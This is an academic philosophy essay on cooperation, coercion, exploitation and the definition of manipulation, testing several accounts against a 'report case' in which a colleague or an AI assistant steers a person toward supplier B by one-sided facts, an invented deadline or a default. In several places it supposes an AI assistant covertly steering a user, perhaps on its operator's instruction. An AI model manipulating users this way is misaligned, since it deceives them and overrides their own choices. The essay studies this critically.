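The distinction between sharing an intention and cooperating also matters in practice. Managers may encourage employees to care about the firm's profits even when higher profits won't benefit the employees and may require strenuous effort from them. If sharing an intention guaranteed cooperation, a manager could make an exploitative arrangement cooperative just by getting employees to adopt his goals.

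### The two conditions

Salomone-Sehr proposes two conditions that are each necessary for cooperation and together sufficient. Under the *Coordination Condition*, people cooperate only if their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose or set of purposes. Two boxers in a clinch constantly adjust to each other but have no common purpose, because each is trying to frustrate the other. Two strangers who pick up bottles on the same beach have the same purpose, but their activities don't interlock. The participants don't need to have the purpose in mind. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a ticket still serves the purpose of preventing accidents, and the assembly-line workers serve their supervisor's purpose even if they don't know what it is.

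Under the *Agency Condition*, people do something (call it φ) cooperatively only if none of them has undermined, or attempted to undermine, a co-participant's agency "as part of the execution of φ". He says people can undermine agency by bypassing it, as in coercion, or by hijacking it, as in exploitation. The condition doesn't require partners to be willing to help each other. For example, two contestants in a singing competition might have to perform a duet for which the judges mark them separately. They have no reason to go out of their way for each other, but he thinks they still cooperate while they sing.

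Salomone-Sehr supports the Agency Condition with a distinction from Edward Craig's theory of knowledge, between an informant and a source of information. A colleague who tells you it is raining is an informant, but if you work it out from her wet coat, she is only a source, as a barometer would be. Craig thinks that people who treat each other as informants treat each other as subjects with a common purpose, not as objects from which to extract a service. Salomone-Sehr extends this from knowledge to joint work in general, so that cooperative partners do not treat one another as "mere props".

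Using a partner as a source is different from treating them as a "mere" source, and people who work well together do the former all the time. If I see you yawn while we are cooking, I may put the coffee on without asking, and this doesn't undermine your agency. Craig's contrast describes an attitude towards a partner, whereas the Agency Condition concerns what one partner does, or tries to do, to another. Someone can take the objectifying attitude without doing any harm, or do the harm while regarding the partner warmly. So the contrast explains why we might value cooperation, but we can't use it to determine when someone has undermined a partner's agency.

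### Acting together without cooperating

If coerced people don't cooperate, it may still be true that they act together. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that they do, using a definition of acting together that leaves cooperation out. He models a plan as a triple ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is a set of actions, G is the set of purposes they serve, and h is a function that represents how the actions depend on one another. In a ballet, A would contain the dancers' steps, G would contain the performance, and h would record which steps have to follow or accompany which. People act together if and only if:

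1. their activities conform to a common plan, and
2. the plan helps to explain why they all conform to it.

The second requirement excludes luck. If two people each happen to form a plan that they both jump at the same moment, and then both jump, they follow a common plan. But they do not act together, because nothing links one person's following the plan to the other's.

This definition doesn't mention what the participants intend or know about each other. Dancers who work for an authoritarian choreographer, and who would each rather be alone on stage, perform together by sticking to their parts. Salomone-Sehr is even inclined to include a dancer who thinks she is performing a solo because the choreographer has lied to her and arranged the stage to hide the others, but he places such cases at the margins. People can also act together under coercion or exploitation, though a kidnapper and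 the victim in his car boot are not acting together.

He wants a definition this broad partly so that it can be used in social criticism. For example, a critic might want to say that a woman who does most of the housework and her husband who pursues a career are carrying out a common plan that neither designed and that oppresses her, even though she may seem to be making individual choices. The critic couldn't say this if acting together had to be cooperative or had to rest on a shared intention.

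In his lecture notes *Salomone-Sehr's Minimalist Account of Joint Action*, Butterfill objects that the definition is too broad. He compares a surgical team with a company's hiring process. Software scores applicants by their universities and hobbies as signs of "culture fit", and a screener forwards the high scorers to a manager, who interviews them with a form that rewards the same traits. Neither employee intends to discriminate, but the plan coordinates their work and produces a uniform workforce. Butterfill says both groups satisfy the definition, but only the surgeons have a common practical orientation, which Salomone-Sehr himself requires of shared activity. A natural reply is that Salomone-Sehr takes a common orientation to be only a common plan, which the screener and the manager have, though they may not want its result. The objection therefore succeeds only if people who act together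 need a closer connection than a plan provides, which is the point in dispute.

### Where manipulation falls

Salomone-Sehr mentions deception as a possible means of exploiting people and as something cooperative partners don't do to each other, but he doesn't analyse manipulation. Manipulation could count as either bypassing or hijacking, but his use of these terms needs some adjustment first.

He classes coercion as bypassing, but threats, like those to the prisoners on the River Kwai, work through the victim's own intentions. Strictly, only physical force bypasses agency. Someone who makes a threat uses the victim's normally working capacity for his own ends, which sounds more like hijacking. Most manipulation then looks like hijacking too. For instance, the lie about the closed motorway leaves the traveller to reason sensibly from a false premise. "Bypassing" suits influence that doesn't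 engage the person's reasoning at all, as when someone accepts a default because she never noticed it.

Coercion and exploitation are only examples in the Agency Condition, so it doesn't depend on which label is right. It does depend on what "undermine" means, which he doesn't define. If it meant damaging a person's capacity to form and act on intentions, a single lie about a motorway would hardly ever qualify. The condition therefore has to cover interference with a particular use of that capacity. The contract scholar Aditi Bagchi, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, describes agency as the capacity to make choices that advance one's own interests and values. This explains what is wrong with the invented deadline in the report case if it rushes the person into choosing before she has compared prices, and price matters to her. But suppose supplier B is better for her employer. The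 lie then leads her to a choice that advances her interests and values, even though she hasn't made it on the merits. An adequate definition must therefore also take into account how she came to choose.

Steering someone covertly doesn't seem to be enough, by itself, to undermine their agency. In some subway stations, footprint stickers on the floor guide passengers along paths that prevent congestion, and many people follow them without thinking. Salomone-Sehr suggests these passengers are perhaps cooperating without knowing it. If he is right, an assistant that writes B into a draft as the default doesn't undermine the person's agency just because she overlooks it. The stickers help passengers do something they already want to do, which is get through the station. A default that served B's sales at the employer's expense would be much harder to defend.

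Salomone-Sehr also thinks that coercion may occasionally support agency. Suppose two thieves have agreed to steal the diamonds from a jewellery shop. Some gold chains near the door are about to distract one of them from the diamonds, and the other coerces him into sticking to the plan. Arguably this helps the first thief do what he had decided to do. Salomone-Sehr therefore concedes that, while undermining agency always prevents cooperation, coercion may do so only typically.

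This concession is reasonable, but people who steer others for their own good could easily abuse it. The example works because the tempted thief had already settled on the diamonds, so his partner holds him to his own decision. In the report case, the person hasn't chosen between the suppliers, so the assistant has no earlier decision to protect. The concession therefore wouldn't justify steering her toward B, even if B were the better choice.

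### Attempts, and influence before the work begins

Suppose the colleague invents the deadline, but the person checks the supplier's website and finds that the offer runs for another month. She says nothing, compares the suppliers carefully and recommends B on the merits. Her agency is intact, but by the wording of the Agency Condition the two still weren't cooperating, because he attempted to undermine her agency. The paper's closing summary mentions only agency that someone has actually undermined, but attempts count as well according to a note, so Salomone-Sehr's considered view is probably that an attempt is enough to rule out cooperation.

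This view is plausible if cooperation depends on how partners treat one another. However, he also thinks that people can violate the condition more or less unintentionally. A business owner may have little choice but to exploit employees if only firms that pay starvation wages can survive. A failed attempt therefore violates the condition because of what the partner was trying to do, while unintended exploitation violates it because of what happens to the victim. Cooperation may require both good conduct and a good result, but the paper doesn't explain why. The difference between attempts and effects matters in the report case because it is uncertain whether an AI assistant can attempt anything. If effects are enough, the assistant could violate the condition even if it can't attempt anything.

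A failed lie may also undermine cooperation on only part of a project. If two people work together for a year and one tells the other a single unsuccessful lie, they have surely still cooperated on most things. We could say that they didn't cooperate on the decision about suppliers but did cooperate on the rest of the report. That seems right, though it means that whether they cooperated depends on how finely we divide up the work.

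Another difficulty is that the condition concerns the execution of the activity, but Bryn threatened Azealia before the match. Read literally, the condition doesn't cover the case that Salomone-Sehr uses to support it. He probably intends a broader reading, since he objects that the players' activity "originates in coercion" and, in another note, treats a coercive offer to take part as a possible violation. Jotwell's reviewer also reads him this way, and says that parties to a contract would have to sustain each other's agency both at the outset and throughout performance.

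The broad reading needs a limit. If Bryn had bullied Azealia into joining the team, but years later Azealia loved playing, could leave whenever she liked and no longer feared Bryn, it would be odd to say that they had never cooperated on a goal. A better test is whether the earlier influence still keeps the person participating. In the match it does, because Azealia accepts the lesser role out of fear. Similarly, if a colleague tricks someone into taking on a report, she isn't fully cooperating with him while she is still deceived, but she may start to cooperate if she learns the truth and decides to carry on.

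Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, treats timing differently. He rules out physical force between partners who are already carrying out a cooperative intention, but he allows threats before or while they form it. In an example he credits to Gilbert, we are cooking dinner when the oven door breaks open, and I shove you against it, over your protests, to keep the heat in. You may be glad afterwards that I did, and we may still have cooked the dinner together intentionally. But while I was using your body to hold the door shut, we weren't cooperating in Blomberg's sense. He therefore accepts some coerced partnerships that Salomone-Sehr excludes, and excludes some helpful force that Salomone-Sehr might allow.

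### Exploitation and the 2024 reply

In *Cooperative Activity, Shared Intention, and Exploitation*, a reply in the same journal, Blomberg and Malmqvist (2024) argue that Salomone-Sehr has captured a different notion of cooperation from the "sociopsychological" one that theorists of shared agency have been studying, and so hasn't overturned those theorists' view. They also object that he interprets the requirement not to undermine agency too strictly, which implausibly implies that people can't cooperate if one exploits the other.

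The first objection has considerable merit. Salomone-Sehr says he means "cooperation" in an informal, everyday sense, and his examples include compliant commuters. Blomberg's earlier paper is instead about the way people normally coordinate when they cook or carry furniture together, which he thinks partly explains why humans have been so successful. A theorist who holds that this kind of activity requires a shared intention can accept everything said about Claude and the old-fashioned firm. Bratman also seems open to other ways of acting together, as Salomone-Sehr acknowledges in a note. But the objection is weaker against Salomone-Sehr's later paper, where he argues directly that people can *act together* without a shared intention. That paper came out about six months before the reply, so it isn't a response to it, but it makes part of his argument independent of the word "cooperation".

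*Exploitation and Joint Action* (Malmqvist and Szigeti, 2019) describes a case of exploitation without force or fraud, which we need to judge the second objection. A woman who has recently migrated to escape poverty needs money for food and rent and has few options. An elderly man offers her housework. He tells her that the work will be hard and the pay very modest, and she knows that he can dismiss her at any time. She accepts because it is the best offer available, and he pays much less than other providers would charge. He hasn't threatened, manipulated or deceived her, and she is better off than before. Yet he seems to exploit her, because he takes advantage of the fact that she can't afford to refuse.

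Suppose they then run the household well. He tells her which foods he can't eat, she plans the meals, and each adjusts to the other's habits. They seem to be cooperating, though on unfair terms. Salomone-Sehr would presumably deny this, since he counts the exploitative activities of capitalist firms as uncooperative even though he accepts that exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed. On his view, workers can still cooperate with each other, since two people on an assembly line needn't exploit one another even if their employer exploits them both.

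But it is hard to see how a low wage, by itself, hijacks the woman's agency. The answer depends on what is wrong with exploitation, and Malmqvist and Szigeti distinguish three main theories:

- Exploiters violate a norm of fairness, for instance by paying too little. This is Alan Wertheimer's approach. If he is right, the man owes the woman money, but he may not have undermined her agency at all.
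- Exploiters degrade their victims or fail to respect them as persons. This is close to Craig's complaint about treating people as objects, though someone can fail to respect a person's agency without impairing it.
- Exploiters dominate their victims to enrich themselves, as Nicholas Vrousalis argues. The man's power to dismiss the woman whenever he likes would then be central, and it is plausible that someone who works under such a power has less control over what she does.

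So even someone who accepts the Agency Condition can deny that exploitation always violates it. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because the objection is to how Salomone-Sehr interprets the condition. In the note about the jewel thieves, he suggests that exploitation, like coercion, may usually, but not always, prevent cooperation. If he accepted this, he could say that the woman and the man cooperate as long as the man doesn't use his power to control how she works. He would have to give up the first version of the footballers example, where Bryn is merely greedy, but he could keep the version with threats.

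Malmqvist and Szigeti are mainly concerned with third parties who benefit from exploitation, and they don't claim that an exploiter and his victim act jointly. They give the old man a son and vary what the son does. In one version, the father saves money and gives it to the son as a surprise, and the son is innocent. In another, the son keeps asking for money and tells his father to cut costs, saying he doesn't care how. He knowingly contributes to the exploitation but isn't an exploiter. In the last version, the son lives at home, suggested hiring the woman, interprets for her and enjoys the meals, and he and his father jointly exploit her.

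Cooperation isn't always admirable, since father and son may satisfy the Agency Condition between themselves while they exploit someone else. The condition also applies only to participants. The dancer who thinks she is performing a solo has still been cooperating with the other dancers if the choreographer who lied to her doesn't count as part of the group. In the report case, the company that operates the assistant might have instructed it to favour B. Whether the company is a participant affects whether its instruction can make the drafting uncooperative, but the person has the same reason to object either way.

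### What depends on the word

Everyone in this debate can agree on what happened at the River Kwai. Whether we add that the prisoners and their captors "didn't cooperate" depends largely on which notion of cooperation we use. Salomone-Sehr says he doesn't need to decide whether we should adopt the usage that excludes coercion, and he accepts that we also have a concept of "full" cooperation, which requires a willingness to help. A psychologist who wants to explain how people carry a sofa downstairs may prefer a notion that ignores how they came to be carrying it, while someone drafting rules for contracts may care a great deal about how the parties came to be working together.

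Other parts of the dispute are substantive. If the dancers and the employees really do act together, we can show that two parties act together without showing that either has intentions about the other. The dispute is also about what the migrant worker has lost. If the man wrongs her only by underpaying her, he can put things right by raising her wages. But if he has also undermined her agency, a fair wage wouldn't be enough, because she would still be working under his control.

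Using "cooperation" in Salomone-Sehr's sense makes it harder to keep moral questions separate. He notes that coercion and exploitation are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, so people who disagree about whether two parties cooperated may really disagree about morality. We might have to decide whether one party wronged the other before we could say whether they cooperated. We can reduce this problem by first asking whether a partner used force, threats or lies, and leaving open whether they were justified. The colleague who invented the deadline lied to pressure someone into a decision, so by the Agency Condition he wasn't cooperating, even if he had a good excuse. In Blomberg's sense he may have been, since he didn't use force.

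## When influence respects a person's reasoning and when it bypasses it

Salomone-Sehr doesn't define what it takes to undermine a partner's agency. Philosophers who study manipulation have worked on much the same problem, and they agree about many examples. Almost all would say that Iago manipulates Othello when he uses planted evidence to convince him that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. They disagree about why this is manipulation, and whether milder influence, such as a one-sided draft, also counts depends on whose definition is used. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) reasonably suggests that manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", but "respect" is as vague as "undermine".

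Manipulation can bypass the victim's reasoning altogether, but it doesn't always. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, discusses a dean who bypasses an academic's reasoning by hiring psychologists to brainwash him into working harder. But Gorin also imagines a politician who doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win religious voters. This politician needs the voters to reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he is like them. None of the tactics that Irving might use on Tonya bypasses her reasoning completely either. A definition of manipulation therefore has to cover some influence that makes use of a person's reasoning, but not all such influence.

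### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits gaslighting, misdirection and the framing of surgical risks, all of which tend to fail once the person notices them. It also explains what victims lose, since they can't assess an influence they don't know about. The word "easily" excludes influences such as footprint stickers that lead passengers through a subway station, which passengers may not notice but could see by looking down.

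However, nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. Some theorists reply that a manipulator must hide his intention, or at least be able to deny it, even if his influence is obvious. But the teenager doesn't hide his intention, and the nagging wouldn't work if he did.

### Trickery and pressure

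Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. This account fits Iago well, who gives Othello a false belief and a misplaced rage. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the result is typically not in the victim's interest. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

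These theorists also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle and Mills used the influencer's own ideals, while others prefer objective ones. Suppose a doctor wrongly but honestly believes that a treatment is dangerous, and frightens a patient away from it. The fear is misplaced, but on Noggle and Mills's view the doctor hasn't manipulated the patient, because he thinks the fear is appropriate.

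Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives two examples of manipulation without trickery. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at his fraternity house because he needs the cheap room and feels he would lose it otherwise. Carola and Taylor may fully understand their situations.

Pressure explains these cases better. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, and she could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. They count such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. But Iago doesn't press Othello to do anything, so pressure can't be necessary for manipulation. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that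 pressure is sufficient. Even that seems too strong, because an employee who says she will resign unless she gets a raise puts pressure on her employer without obviously manipulating him.

Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we call two such different things manipulation.

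### Interfering with how a person responds to reasons

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator exploits the person's ability to respond to reasons without destroying it, as in the lie about the closed motorway. Renzo's account also suggests a definition of "undermine" for the Agency Condition.

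It is less clear which reasons matter. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers distinguish objective reasons from subjective ones, and moral reasons from prudential ones. Suppose Irving makes Tonya feel terrible about breaking a promise, and she keeps it. If the promise gave her a moral reason to keep it, he may have helped her respond to that reason. But if she keeps the promise only to stop feeling terrible, he may have made her do the right thing for the wrong reason.

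In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure with his "Mistake Account", according to which a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake. A trick causes a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, while pressure causes people to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. The parent who buys the phone for a quiet evening, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes this second kind of mistake.

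Taylor is a problem for this account, because he may correctly judge that a few unwanted beers are worth a cheap room. If so, he doesn't act against his better judgment, and the other residents have only made his options worse. Noggle could deny that they manipulate him, but peer pressure is one of the cases he wanted to explain.

### Careless influence and family resemblance

Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He thinks theorists have paid too little attention to this indifference and too much to what manipulators intend. He compares it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk that is indifferent to whether it is true.

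His best example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because they do. She isn't trying to make them believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. The account can also cover people who don't realise what they are doing. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but she plausibly manipulates them.

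Klenk's definition seems to cover a great deal that nobody minds, since people often choose methods of influence because they work. A job candidate, for example, wears a good suit to make an impression, though it reveals almost nothing about how she will do the job.

Cohen (2025) treats "manipulation" as a cluster concept, which has clear cases but no strict definition or sharp boundary. He thinks we see influence as manipulation when comparing it to operating a mechanism seems apt. Features that make the comparison more apt include exploiting the person's vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary, so Iago and a nagging teenager can both be manipulators while having little in common.

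This view doesn't settle borderline cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, reply to a similar worry by comparing manipulation to mountains, which geologists can study without knowing exactly where the category ends. They also argue that if all cases of manipulation share no single feature, then no single moral reason counts against all of them. It therefore makes sense to follow Barnhill's more recent advice and ask which feature of an influence prompted the accusation of manipulation, and whether that feature is objectionable. A person learns more about a partner this way than by deciding whether the influence counts as manipulation.

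### Manipulation and autonomy

Most manipulation leaves a person's general capacity for agency intact, though cults may be an exception. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz describes a process that damages or destroys a person's sense of self and competence as an agent, so that cult members seem to harm themselves while doing what they say they want.

Ordinary manipulation is more limited. Many philosophers say it undermines the victim's autonomy, her ability to govern her life by her own judgment. Joseph Raz writes that manipulating a person "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" rather than interfering with their options, as coercion does.

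Sarah Buss disputed this in 2005 with two arguments. First, a manipulator doesn't take away his victim's choice, and usually relies on her making one. Second, autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it and may even require it. Defenders of the link with autonomy can answer that the harmless kinds of courtship aren't wrongful manipulation. They can also answer that false beliefs make people less able to achieve their chosen goals, which seems right. If someone wants the cheapest adequate supplier and a colleague misleads her about prices, she still makes the choice but doesn't get the supplier she was trying to choose.

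There are also cases in which manipulation seems to support a person's own decision. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving uses some manipulative tactic to stop her, perhaps by exaggerating how disappointed her friends would be. Like the thief who keeps his partner's mind on the diamonds, he holds her to something that she has already decided. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy has several possible responses:

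- Irving does nothing wrong, because he increases her autonomy. But then he would have no reason to prefer an honest method, and it seems that he does.
- He undermines her autonomy briefly and supports it overall. This explains why an honest method would have been better and why he may still be justified. It won't satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it.
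- Renzo appeals to respect instead. Even a manipulator who wants you to achieve your own goal doesn't treat you as free to decide whether to pursue it. He imposes on you the end of achieving yours.

Gorin is more permissive about a different patient, whose bout of severe depression makes it hard for her to make the decision that fits her own considered judgments. Her doctor presents the statistics in a way that helps her make it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing even slightly wrong, because she isn't sufficiently responsive to reasons at the time and there are good reasons for the decision from her own point of view.

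Both of Gorin's conditions matter. Tonya may satisfy the second, but nothing in the story shows that she meets the first, which is being unable to respond to reasons. She may be weakening or changing her mind, and Irving could find out which by talking to her. Without the first condition, anyone confident about what a partner "really" wanted could manipulate them with a clear conscience. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* that manipulators insult people's dignity and displace the choices of those whose lives are at stake. The second objection is practical and would apply to Irving even if autonomy had no value in itself, since Tonya probably knows more than he does about her own life.

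### Manipulation as a social lubricant

According to the encyclopedia, Cohen holds that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems so only because we think of extreme examples. He counts many ways of getting past awkwardness and misunderstanding as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes better. His book's description calls manipulation a "lubricant" of social frictions. He concludes that something so important to human cooperation can't be bad at its core.

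Suppose Ana and Tom are working together, and Ana praises the first wall Tom paints more warmly than it deserves. Tom relaxes and paints the second one better. It would be priggish to accuse Ana of wronging him.

Part of this disagreement comes from Cohen's broad use of "manipulation". If reassuring a nervous colleague is manipulation, then most manipulation is probably harmless, but so is most influence. Some psychologists use the word almost as a synonym for "influence", which may be convenient in research, but in ordinary conversation people usually mean it as a criticism. A neutral definition also doesn't explain why some cases are wrong.

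One can also accept Cohen's examples without accepting his conclusion. Marcia Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that some contexts defeat it entirely and other considerations may outweigh it. An audience has no complaint when a playwright works on its emotions, and a footballer may trick a defender into moving the wrong way. In Allen Wood's example, a politician skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having guards remove him, and we may admire the politician for it. Even Noggle, who considers manipulation always presumptively immoral, allows that extreme situations can justify it.

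Friction can also be useful to people who work together. If Ana praises Tom's painting to head off his objection to the colour, she prevents a disagreement they needed to have. They go on painting happily, but Tom has lost his say in the colour. If she often praises him tactically, he can also no longer learn from her opinions how well he paints. Cohen may well be right that mild manipulation keeps many partnerships going, but his argument is much better at excusing influence on how partners feel while they work than influence on what they decide.

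### True statements and sound arguments

A partner can manipulate someone while saying only true things. Gorin imagines Dr Rasmussin, whose 90-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment. Rasmussin thinks it would be futile and has already decided not to provide it. To avoid a quarrel, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it, without knowing that he would never have given it to her.

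The doctor takes advantage of a bias in how people hear numbers, but Gorin thinks manipulation doesn't require any flaw in the victim's reasoning. Someone who cares only whether a reason works will use good reasons when they work best. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and I spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin says I was manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to trust me.

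This conclusion is controversial. Renzo's definition doesn't seem to cover the case, because I help you respond to your reasons while preparing to lie to you. One could say that the plan to lie was wrong but there was nothing wrong with the good advice. Still, the example describes a real danger between partners. A colleague might be honest about small matters so that nobody checks what he says about a large one, which makes that honesty part of the deception.

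One-sided evidence is a more common problem. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines "rational manipulation" by five conditions:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate evidence that he might take to count against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention this evidence, because she is worried that it would mislead him.
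5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The persuader doesn't lie, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey also allows her to put her best points first, to leave out weaker ones if time is short, and to skip evidence that she knows the other person already has.

Otherwise, Breakey argues, she wrongs him in three ways. First, she acts without his consent, since he presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and she gains his confidence by appearing to give a complete case. Second, she fails to respect him as a thinker, because she substitutes her own reasoning for his without telling him. Third, she makes his later choices less his own. He may also end up with a fragile belief. When he comes across the missing evidence, he won't know how to answer it, and he may stop trusting her.

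Stephen John similarly argues that, in science communication, experts may have good reason to withhold some of how scientists normally work. Many people have an idealised picture of science, so openness can lead them to doubt true findings about the climate. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that people deciding what others can handle tend to overestimate their own rationality. Even if John is right about climate scientists, his argument is weak between collaborators, because a colleague can mention the awkward fact and explain why he thinks it doesn't matter, whereas a scientist can't correct the misunderstandings of millions of readers one by one.

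Even someone who gives all the evidence can fail to respect a partner. The encyclopedia describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want them. This doesn't seem to be manipulation, but it is still excessive. George Tsai, whom Breakey quotes, observes that it sometimes matters that a choice is "one's own" and not only that it is right. Collaborators have more licence than strangers to keep arguing, because a bad joint decision affects them both. A co-author can reasonably raise a serious objection a second time. He has less excuse for raising it a fifth time, or for lecturing his partner about a part of the work they agreed to leave to her.

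### Verdicts on the report case

The table shows whether each of the four ways of steering someone towards supplier B counts as manipulation under the accounts. As before, suppose that a human colleague does the steering and sincerely thinks B is better. The person being steered cares about price but doesn't yet know that A is cheaper.

| Account | (a) Open argument | (b) One-sided facts | (c) Invented deadline | (d) Default |
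|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if she can't easily spot the gap | Yes, if she can't easily check | No, if B is plain in the draft |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996) | No | Yes, if he thinks price matters | Yes | Only if he means it to mislead |
| Pressure | No, unless he badgers her | No | Yes | Barely |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes, if he means her to miss a real reason | Yes | Only if he means to stop her weighing reasons |
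| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | No | Yes, if she misjudges the price as a result | Yes | Only if it works through a mistake |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Only if he would say anything that worked | Probably | Yes | Yes, if he chose it only because defaults stick |
| Cluster (Cohen) | Hardly | To some degree | Clearly | Slightly |

The invented deadline is the easy case, although it is wrong for different reasons on different accounts. It is a lie, and it also pressures her by making it seem that she will lose something by waiting.

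If the colleague left the price out of the one-sided draft because he knows it matters and wants the person to overlook it, he is tricking her. If he honestly believes that the price is a distraction and that she would give it too much weight, he hasn't manipulated her by Noggle's 1996 test, since he is trying to direct her attention to what he thinks is important. Breakey would still object, because his definition is meant to cover sincere persuaders. Breakey has the better view of this case, because the person cares about price and hasn't made up her mind, so she is entitled to decide how much it should count.

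The accounts disagree most about the default. A colleague might write B into the draft because something has to go there, and expect her to read it critically. He might also do it because he knows she is tired and will leave whatever is there. The draft would be the same in either case. The open argument raises a similar problem for Klenk's account, on which the verdict depends on whether the colleague would have used a bad argument if it had worked better. She can't learn that from his arguments, however carefully she checks them.

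Breakey's "sunlight test" is easier to apply. An influence passes if it could still work when the other person understood it and consented to it. Dowding and Oprea likewise propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. If the colleague admitted that he had invented the deadline, it would no longer hurry her. If he said that he had left out the price in case it put her off, she would look it up. But he could easily say, "I've put B for now, so change it if you disagree." By this test, the default is acceptable as long as he is willing to point it out. However, the test only detects hidden influence, so it would miss Mark's threat to hurt himself, which works because Carola understands it.

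The person choosing a supplier could complain about the false deadline even if B were the better supplier. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks us to suppose that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago brought him to it.

### Candour and advance consent between partners

Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. This helps explain why the same omission can be acceptable from a salesman but not from a partner. According to Breakey, a persuader doesn't rationally manipulate someone who has a compelling reason to expect one-sided evidence. Customers know that a salesman is trying to sell them something, and judges tell jurors that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence. Two colleagues who write a recommendation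 together have no such reason to expect one-sided evidence from each other.

Partners are also likely to rely on each other more. If one collects information about the suppliers while the other writes the argument, the writer stops looking for information herself. Leaving out supplier A's price then does more harm than it would in a brochure, because she would have checked a brochure. But partners owe each other candour mainly about the shared task. Tom needn't tell Ana that he hopes to sell his half of the house, but if he knows that the paint will peel within a year, he should tell her.

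This expectation also bears on Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, and that wrongful manipulators infringe some other right. It is hard to say what right a stranger infringes by mentioning only the advantages of B. Between collaborators, a plausible candidate is the right to relevant information that one partner has undertaken to find for both.

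Expectations are sometimes unclear. Breakey gives the example of a friend who sells cars. You might expect him to be frank about a car's faults because he is your friend, while he assumes you know he is at work. If the person in the report case had asked for a draft that argues for one side, her colleague could leave A's price out of it without manipulating her. But if she hasn't yet chosen a side, he should still tell her about the price separately, because her request covered only what goes in the draft.

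Partners can also agree in advance to stronger forms of influence. An athlete may want her coach to shame her into another lap. A writer who finishes nothing without a deadline may ask her editor to set false ones. *The Value of Manipulation in Trust Relationships* (2025) argues that consenting to manipulation by someone you trust doesn't in itself show weak autonomy and need not involve a betrayal of trust. The writer's request supports this, because she is using her agency sensibly to deal with a weakness she knows she has.

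It is debatable whether the editor still manipulates her. On the trickery account he does, because he causes her to believe something false. But she knows that some of his deadlines will be false, though not which ones. Her consent is a better reason to think he doesn't wrong her than to think he doesn't manipulate her. He probably doesn't violate the Agency Condition either, because she consented and he is helping her carry out her own plan.

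The writer's consent has to affect what the editor is willing to do. Kleingeld, interpreting Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means, emphasises that we must make our use of others conditional on their consent as a matter of moral principle. An editor who would have lied about the deadline without the writer's consent doesn't meet this requirement, even if the writer did agree.

Advance consent would also change the case of the abusive partner. Suppose that on the day she left, Tonya had told Irving to stop her from going back by any means short of force. Renzo's complaint that Irving imposes an end on her would be much weaker, because she gave him the task. It wouldn't disappear, since she might later change her mind for good reasons, and it isn't obvious that her earlier decision should prevail. People who consent to such influence therefore need a way to withdraw. Withdrawing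 is difficult if the influence is hidden, because they can't object to a particular lie while they still believe it. The writer and her editor could agree that he will tell her the truth if she ever asks in earnest whether a deadline is real.

Consent is also limited to what the person agreed to. If the person in the report case asks her colleague to hurry her along, he may tell her that the report is due on Thursday when it is due on Friday, but he may not tell her that B's offer expires tonight, because that lie would also influence which supplier she recommends, and she didn't ask for help with that.

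## Whether an AI system can act jointly with a person, or manipulate one

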